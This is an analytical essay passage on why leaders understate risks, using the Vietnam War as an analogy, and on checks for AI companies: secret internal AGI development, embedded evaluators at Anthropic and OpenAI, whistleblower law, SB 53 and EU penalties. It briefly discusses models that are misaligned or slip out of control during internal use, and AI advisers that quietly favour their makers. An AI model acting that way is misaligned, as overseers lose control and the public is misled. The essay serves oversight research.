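A leader who can develop AI in secret doesn't need to mislead anyone about it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of *AI 2027*, considered secret development in AI Futures' *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

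Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before the public heard about it. He expected them to keep AGI secret for longer while using it to build stronger systems, because their leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down. A few dozen people would have to judge whether the new systems were trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. They might judge wrongly and lose control of the systems without noticing, and even if they judged correctly, they would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

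He thought even leaders with bad intentions would tell the president about the project, because if an employee later exposed it, a president who already knew would be more likely to treat the employee as a traitor than to shut the project down.

Stix and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the companies' commercial incentives. Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, a company may earn more by using its best model to improve the next one than by selling access to it. Keeping the model private also denies it to competitors. The public usually learns what AI can do by using it, so people outside might not notice that a company was pulling far ahead. They feared that a small group could use this lead to gain enough power to disrupt democracy. They acknowledged that there was very little public evidence about how companies used AI internally.

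The law does little to correct this. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that most legal duties begin only when a company releases a system to outsiders. Yet Anthropic argued in its August report that misaligned models were more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use. The commentator Brinsa argues that when a model helps to build its successor, any oversight has to happen between the internal advance and the public announcement.

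The main argument for secrecy is security. Foreign spies might steal a model, terrorists might misuse it, and competitors might speed up if they learned what was possible. Kokotajlo once found the argument about competitors persuasive, but changed his mind because he thought rivals were already racing about as hard as they could. He would still keep a model's files from terrorists but tell the public what it can do and why its makers think it is safe. He also expected China to find out anyway. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, hid it from most of Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding, but Soviet spies learned about it.

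This is a good reply to the worry about China, but a weaker one to the worry about other American companies, which have nothing like the Soviet Union's spies. Even a company that is already working as hard as it can might learn from a rival's announcement which approach to try. Kokotajlo says he isn't confident in his view.

Events since 2025 partly support Kokotajlo. Todd counts *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, among the most accurate forecasts, with AI developing 70–90% as fast as it described, but that doesn't show he was right about secrecy. The White House now gets early access to some models under rules it won't publish. But Anthropic told the public in August that it had a model stronger than any it sold, which Kokotajlo expected a company to keep secret.

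### How well the premises hold

The Vietnam pattern fits AI best when a company has bad news about its own models that outsiders can't check, and when the possible harm is irreversible. It is least applicable to what leaders say about the general direction of AI, because many of them have publicly given alarming warnings about it.

| Premise | Vietnam, July 1965 | Advanced AI, 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
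| Leaders have a worse internal estimate than the public | A plan for 175,000 men, with 125,000 announced | Private data on unreleased models and the speed of research, but no agreed probability of catastrophe | True of some specific facts, unproven for catastrophe |
| The plan needs consent | Money from Congress and soldiers from the draft | Private money, local permits and legislators who leave companies alone | Weaker than in 1965, except when companies want new laws |
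| Candour would endanger consent | An open debate about cost could have sunk domestic bills | The public is already worried, and some leaders warn openly | Uncertain, and most plausible for flaws in products now on sale |
| Exposure comes late or costs little | Secret records published after six years | Weeks or months for some incidents, possibly too late for an irreversible disaster | True of the worst harms, often false for smaller ones |

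## Ways to make understatement harder

A leader understates a risk when the support she gains by doing so outweighs the penalty she expects. A check can leave her less to hide, expose the understatement sooner, increase the penalty or reduce the support she gains.

### Estimates the leader doesn't control

Leaders find it harder to understate a cost if an independent body publishes an estimate before the decision. The United States created the Congressional Budget Office in 1974, and Britain set up its Office for Budget Responsibility in 2010.

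In September 2002, six months before the invasion of Iraq, the CBO estimated that an occupation would cost $1–4 billion a month. The estimate was too low (the war later cost more than $10 billion a month), but it was more useful than Wolfowitz's range of $10–100 billion because readers could multiply it by however long they expected the troops to stay. At $4 billion a month, five years would have cost $240 billion, more than any figure the administration gave.

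Once independent forecasts are routine, leaving one out looks suspicious. In September 2022 the British government announced £45 billion of tax cuts without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility. Investors sold government bonds, the Bank of England stepped in to calm the market, and the prime minister, Liz Truss, resigned within a month. The cuts also alarmed investors, so the missing forecast explains only part of what followed. Still, the episode fits the theory of unravelling, because investors knew the government could have had a forecast.

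Governments can get around a budget office by controlling its assumptions. The OBR has to base its forecasts on stated policy, so for more than a decade British chancellors counted revenue from rises in fuel duty that they later cancelled. A budget office bound by the same rule in 1966 might have had to accept the Pentagon's assumption that the fighting in Vietnam would end by June 1967.

Another approach, *reference-class forecasting*, ignores the details of a project and looks at what happened to similar ones. The forecaster lists how far comparable finished projects went over budget, then adds enough to the new estimate to cover most of those overruns. Britain's transport department adopted the method in 2004, using data from Flyvbjerg and his colleagues. For a railway, planners had to add 40% to the estimate for an even chance of staying within budget and 57% for an 80% chance.

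An early test was a proposed tram line in Edinburgh with a basic cost of £255 million. Its promoters had added about a quarter for contingencies, bringing the total to roughly £320 million. The new method gave a budget of £357 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £400 million for an 80% chance. The method corrects for deceit, optimism and the winner's curse together, so nobody has to work out which of them made the first estimate too low.

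The method has done better in studies than in British practice. In 2016 the Belgian researchers Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke compared it with standard forecasting techniques on real projects and found it the most accurate for both cost and time. But Edinburgh's trams, on a different and shortened route, cost £776 million against a budget of £545 million. In 2013 the government budgeted £42.6 billion for HS2, a high-speed railway from London to Manchester and Leeds. That budget included contingencies of about half the basic cost. By 2024 the company building the railway expected the section from London to Birmingham alone to cost at least that much, even after adjusting for general inflation.

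Adding 50% to the basic estimate doesn't help much if nobody has designed the project properly yet. Sponsors can also cut the basic estimate before anyone adds to it, or argue that their project is unlike all the earlier ones.

AI companies have some grounds for that last argument, because there is no set of past AI catastrophes to compare with. Reference classes would work better for narrower claims. If a company has called 40 kinds of accident "unlikely" and ten of them have happened, readers know roughly what the word means when that company uses it.

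### Assessors inside the company

Some AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. These evaluators have much the same access to systems and records as staff, so people outside the leadership can also see the company's internal estimate of the risk. Anthropic gives a similar reason in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), saying it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

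External tests of a finished model miss much. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught July's break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm inside a company long before release, and the danger depends on the company's monitoring as well as the model.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working in its offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have about the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research published its terms in some detail in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), as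 did Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected evaluations |
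| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, but nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Predefined categories, which Anthropic applies | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

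All three assessors can tell readers if redactions affected their conclusions. This is an improvement on the terms of METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment section. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that those terms allowed Anthropic to block publication.

The most damaging of the terms bars Transluce from publishing what it finds about internal models. Transluce will see at least one such model, and the gap between a company's best internal model and the best one it sells is the closest thing in AI to Johnson's hidden troop plan. The unredacted report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the directors will know more than before. That is useful if the problem is that bad news doesn't reach them, but the public still won't know what Transluce found.

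According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since a junior engineer may be wrong about what the company is doing. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. But an engineer with bad news about her boss's project will probably hesitate to contact Apollo at all.

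Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

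Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is pleased that OpenAI embedded evaluators voluntarily, but thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire looks more like a contractor than an assessor, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR's role seems stronger, since METR can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks).

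The bigger weakness is that a company can withdraw access it gave voluntarily. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published in September, Gyges (2026) argued that it was not, because METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR itself had acknowledged that some of its people had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a building with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

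METR's November finding that Anthropic may already have crossed its own threshold in July is decent evidence that these ties have not made METR timid. But it doesn't answer the point about authority, because METR still needs companies to provide access and computing for most of its assessments. The exceptions listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* are Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. METR could test these without the companies' involvement because anyone can download them, but it can't learn from a download how a company uses its model internally.

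Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. Examiners have legal powers that METR lacks, but even these don't ensure that problems get fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve had 31 open warnings about it, by the Fed's own account about three times as many as for similar banks. Its supervisors had spotted several of the problems but did too little to make the bank fix them. The law also keeps examiners' findings secret, so depositors didn't know about the warnings. METR, by contrast, can warn the public but can't order Anthropic to do anything.

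Two letters of 4 December show the limits of Anthropic's openness. A committee of the British House of Commons had requested the unredacted version of METR's report on AI research at the company. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused, for the same reasons the company had given for the redactions. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

The committee's chairman, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material but said that this did not rule out sharing it in confidence, which is a fair distinction as long as the committee does not leak the copy. Governments have faced the limits of voluntary access before. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic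 had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute.

Better access would not solve the lack of standards for assessing risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone is ready to "verify" or "audit" claims about losing control of AI, because companies don't make standardised claims and there are no settled methods for checking them. Accountants can apply shared rules consistently, but an assessor who concludes that a model is safe is giving an expert opinion. Readers who can't see the evidence are then relying on METR's judgement instead of the company's. Cotra would prefer the evidence to be public so that many researchers could debate it and standards could develop.

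Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require access to the model's files, according to EconoTimes's summary of her remarks. For now, embedded assessors are probably better at catching a company whose statements contradict its own records than at establishing how dangerous a model is.

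### Insiders who tell

Employees can expose a leader without anyone's permission. In the best-known American case, the Pentagon Papers, this took years. McNamara commissioned the study in 1967, and his staff finished it in January 1969. Ellsberg began copying it that autumn and tried to interest senators in it before he gave it to *The New York Times*, which began publishing on 13 June 1971. By then, almost six years had passed since Johnson's July 1965 announcement, and Johnson had been out of office for more than two years.

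The Nixon administration got a court order to stop publication, but on 30 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government had not justified censoring the newspapers in advance. The ruling protected the press much better than it protected sources. Prosecutors charged Ellsberg with crimes carrying a possible 115 years in prison. He went free in 1973 only because the judge threw out the case, before any jury verdict, over government misconduct that included a burglary at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist.

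Ellsberg, in *Secrecy and National Security Whistleblowing*, counts two large leaks of national security documents in forty years, his own and the WikiLeaks releases. He thinks officials stay silent mostly, but not only, because they fear for their careers. They also take pride in being trusted with secrets, and a leaker loses that identity along with his friends. For at least fifteen years after Ellsberg's trial, nearly all his former colleagues refused to be in a room with him. He had also lied easily to a close friend who asked about the study, because lying to outsiders had long been part of the job.

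He argues that a leaker usually needs documents, since the public tends to believe official denials over one person's word. Documents make a leak more effective, but they also make leaking harder on the leaker, because colleagues see copying secret papers as the worst kind of betrayal. A leader can exploit the need for documents by putting less in writing and telling fewer people.

Ellsberg came to regret not speaking up sooner. He had read highly classified papers on Vietnam at the Pentagon in 1964 and 1965, and he later urged officials in his position to go to Congress and the press before a war began instead of years into it. This is good advice if the aim is to change a decision, but it is harder to follow than speaking up later. An official who speaks up early can't yet point to any harm, and her warning may turn out to be wrong because her superiors would have dropped the policy anyway.

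Employees of AI companies now have some legal protection when they report risks. California's SB 53 covers staff who assess or manage serious safety risks. It bars developers from punishing them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. These protections cover a fairly small group, though, and don't extend to someone who gives documents to a reporter, as Ellsberg did. Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblowing law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

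Companies can also buy silence. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise it. Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to forfeit most of his family's wealth. The story led OpenAI to drop the terms within days, but the public had no way to know how many people had already signed and kept quiet.

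### Legal duties and penalties

SB 53 is one of the few laws that directly punish a company for misleading the public about catastrophic danger. Its ban on misleading statements also covers a developer's "management of catastrophic risk" and, for large developers, whether they follow their own published safety framework. The law makes an exception for good-faith statements that were "reasonable under the circumstances". This exception would very likely cover Anthropic's August claim that AI had not yet doubled its pace, because the claim matched the company's central estimate.

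Only the attorney general can seek the fine, which is at most $1 million per violation. The law defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for a violation is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. The embarrassment of losing a case would probably hurt a company more than the fine. California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, but the suit alleges inadequate safeguards, so it may not show how courts will interpret the rule on misleading statements.

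The duty to report incidents may matter more. Developers have 15 days to tell California's emergency services office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public will learn much less than officials, because the office will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows the Californian law, but it shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. In March the White House requested a federal ban on state rules, and companies that oppose both laws can lobby for it.

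The European Commission can impose much larger penalties. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models and restrict their sale. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million. Giving the Commission misleading information is one of the grounds for a fine. But the Commission has to keep trade secrets confidential, so these powers do more to stop companies misleading regulators than to stop them misleading the public. The powers are only four months old, and there is little evidence yet of how well they deter companies.

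Securities law has been tested far more, but it protects investors. For example, a chemical company might hide a flaw that could poison a town, in an accident that would cost its shareholders $2 billion and the residents much more. If the flaw comes to light and the share price falls, shareholders can sue over a misleading prospectus. The residents never bought shares, so they have no claim under that law, although they could sue over any injuries. Securities law also doesn't cover what governments tell the public about wars, and American voters can't sue a president for misleading them about one.

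Heavier penalties for false statements also give a company a reason not to investigate its risks. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act partly address this by requiring the largest developers to assess serious risks and be truthful about them. A reluctant company can still do a shallow assessment, which is hard to prove without an insider's help.

### A smaller gain from misleading

Legislators can make understatement less rewarding by approving only what the leader announced. A low first figure gains her less if she has to come back for approval when she needs more. In 2000 Congress limited the American military presence in Colombia to 500 people, so the administration had to ask permission when it wanted 800 in 2004. A similar limit in July 1965 would have held Johnson to the 125,000 men he had announced unless Congress approved more. That was about two-thirds of the number he had in Vietnam by the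 end of the year.

This works only if the second vote is a real choice. Under a 1980s law known as Nunn–McCurdy, the Pentagon must cancel a weapon whose cost has risen by 25% unless the secretary of defense certifies that the country needs it. In July 2024 the Pentagon announced that its new Sentinel nuclear missile would cost about $141 billion, 81% more than it had estimated four years earlier, but certified that the country needed it. Projects are hard to cancel by the time their true cost comes out, because they already have contractors, employees and supporters in Congress.

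Leaders also have less reason to understate risks if the public is harder to fool. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman suggests that very capable AI advisers could help people tell when politicians are lying. His main example is Covid-19, where local Chinese officials had a personal reason to play down the first cases. Senior leaders with good AI advisers could have worked out what was happening from the mixed reports from lower officials. And if every voter knew what the most reliable forecast was, a politician who ignored it would look much worse when things went wrong.

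An adviser like this would be most useful where the facts are public but people fail to draw the conclusion. It could have told voters in 1966 that the war budget assumed peace by the following June. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, receivers were too generous to senders who said nothing, and a good adviser would correct that too. It could not have told anyone that McNamara had written the figure of 175,000 in a secret memo, though it might have listed the questions Johnson had avoided.

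Shulman acknowledges that people might not know whether to trust ChatGPT if they asked it how to regulate OpenAI and it recommended a rule that suits OpenAI. He expects testing and verifying such advice to take a lot of work, but thinks it may be possible to inspect an AI more thoroughly than a human expert. He also hopes that systems built by political opponents would agree on matters of fact, so that a conservative who distrusts one company's model could get the same answer about vaccines from another company's model.

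When rival companies' models agree about vaccines, their agreement is good evidence because the companies have different politics and no shared stake in the answer. Agreement about AI regulation is much weaker evidence because all the companies might benefit from the same mistake. Governments could also influence the models' answers. If an administration can take a model off the market within hours, the company may consider changing the model's answers without being asked. Outsiders could test for bias by asking a model the same question about its maker and about a competitor, but subtle bias would be hard to find.

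The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted that people would listen, since many already ignore sources with excellent records. He also said politicians would use the advisers to win. In 2020, for example, Trump's opponents might have asked how to delay a vaccine until after the election. Such advice could also help a leader give a true but misleading account of a war, so the effect on candour depends on whether voters or leaders benefit more from the technology.

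### Which checks change the leader's choice

The earlier numerical example can show roughly how strong each check has to be. Approval is worth 100 to the leader, and understating the cost raises her chance of getting it from 40% to 80%. Without any new check, she has a 50% chance of losing 60 after four years, a loss she discounts by a fifth a year. The size of each change below is invented.

| Check | What changes | Gain from misleading | Expected penalty | Does understating pay? |
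|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 40 | 12 | Yes |
| Heavier fine | Penalty doubles to 120 | 40 | 25 | Yes |
| Protected insiders | 80% chance of exposure, after two years | 40 | 31 | Yes |
| Embedded assessor with wide access | 90% chance of exposure, after three months | 40 | 51 | No |
| Embedded assessor with narrow access | 50% chance of exposure, after three months | 40 | 28 | Yes |
| AI advisers | Understating wins approval 60% of the time | 20 | 12 | Yes |
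| Independent estimate before the vote | Understating wins approval 50% of the time | 10 | 12 | No, but only just |
| Second vote, with an even chance of passing | An understated approval is worth 50 | 0 | 12 | No |

The two rows on embedded assessors differ only in the chance that the assessor finds the problem and can publish it. If exposure comes after three months, that chance must exceed about 70% to deter the leader. Redactions and restrictions on access to internal models or on conversations with staff all lower it, so fairly technical clauses in assessors' agreements with a company could determine whether the agreements change its behaviour.

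The second vote stops deterring understatement if projects that have already started nearly always win it. If they win 90% of second votes, an approval won by understating the risk is worth 90 to the leader instead of 50, the gain from understating rises from zero to 32, and the leader goes back to misleading people.

Checks that are too weak alone can also be enough in combination. AI advisers cut the gain to 20 and protected insiders raise the expected penalty to 31, so with both in place the leader does better by telling the truth. An independent estimate may help more than the table shows, because an honest leader can use it to prove that she isn't hiding anything. That should raise the 40% chance that she wins approval if she is candid.

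The table leaves out irreversible harm. If nobody can undo an AI disaster, the checks that matter are the ones that let people learn about the potential harm before the decision.
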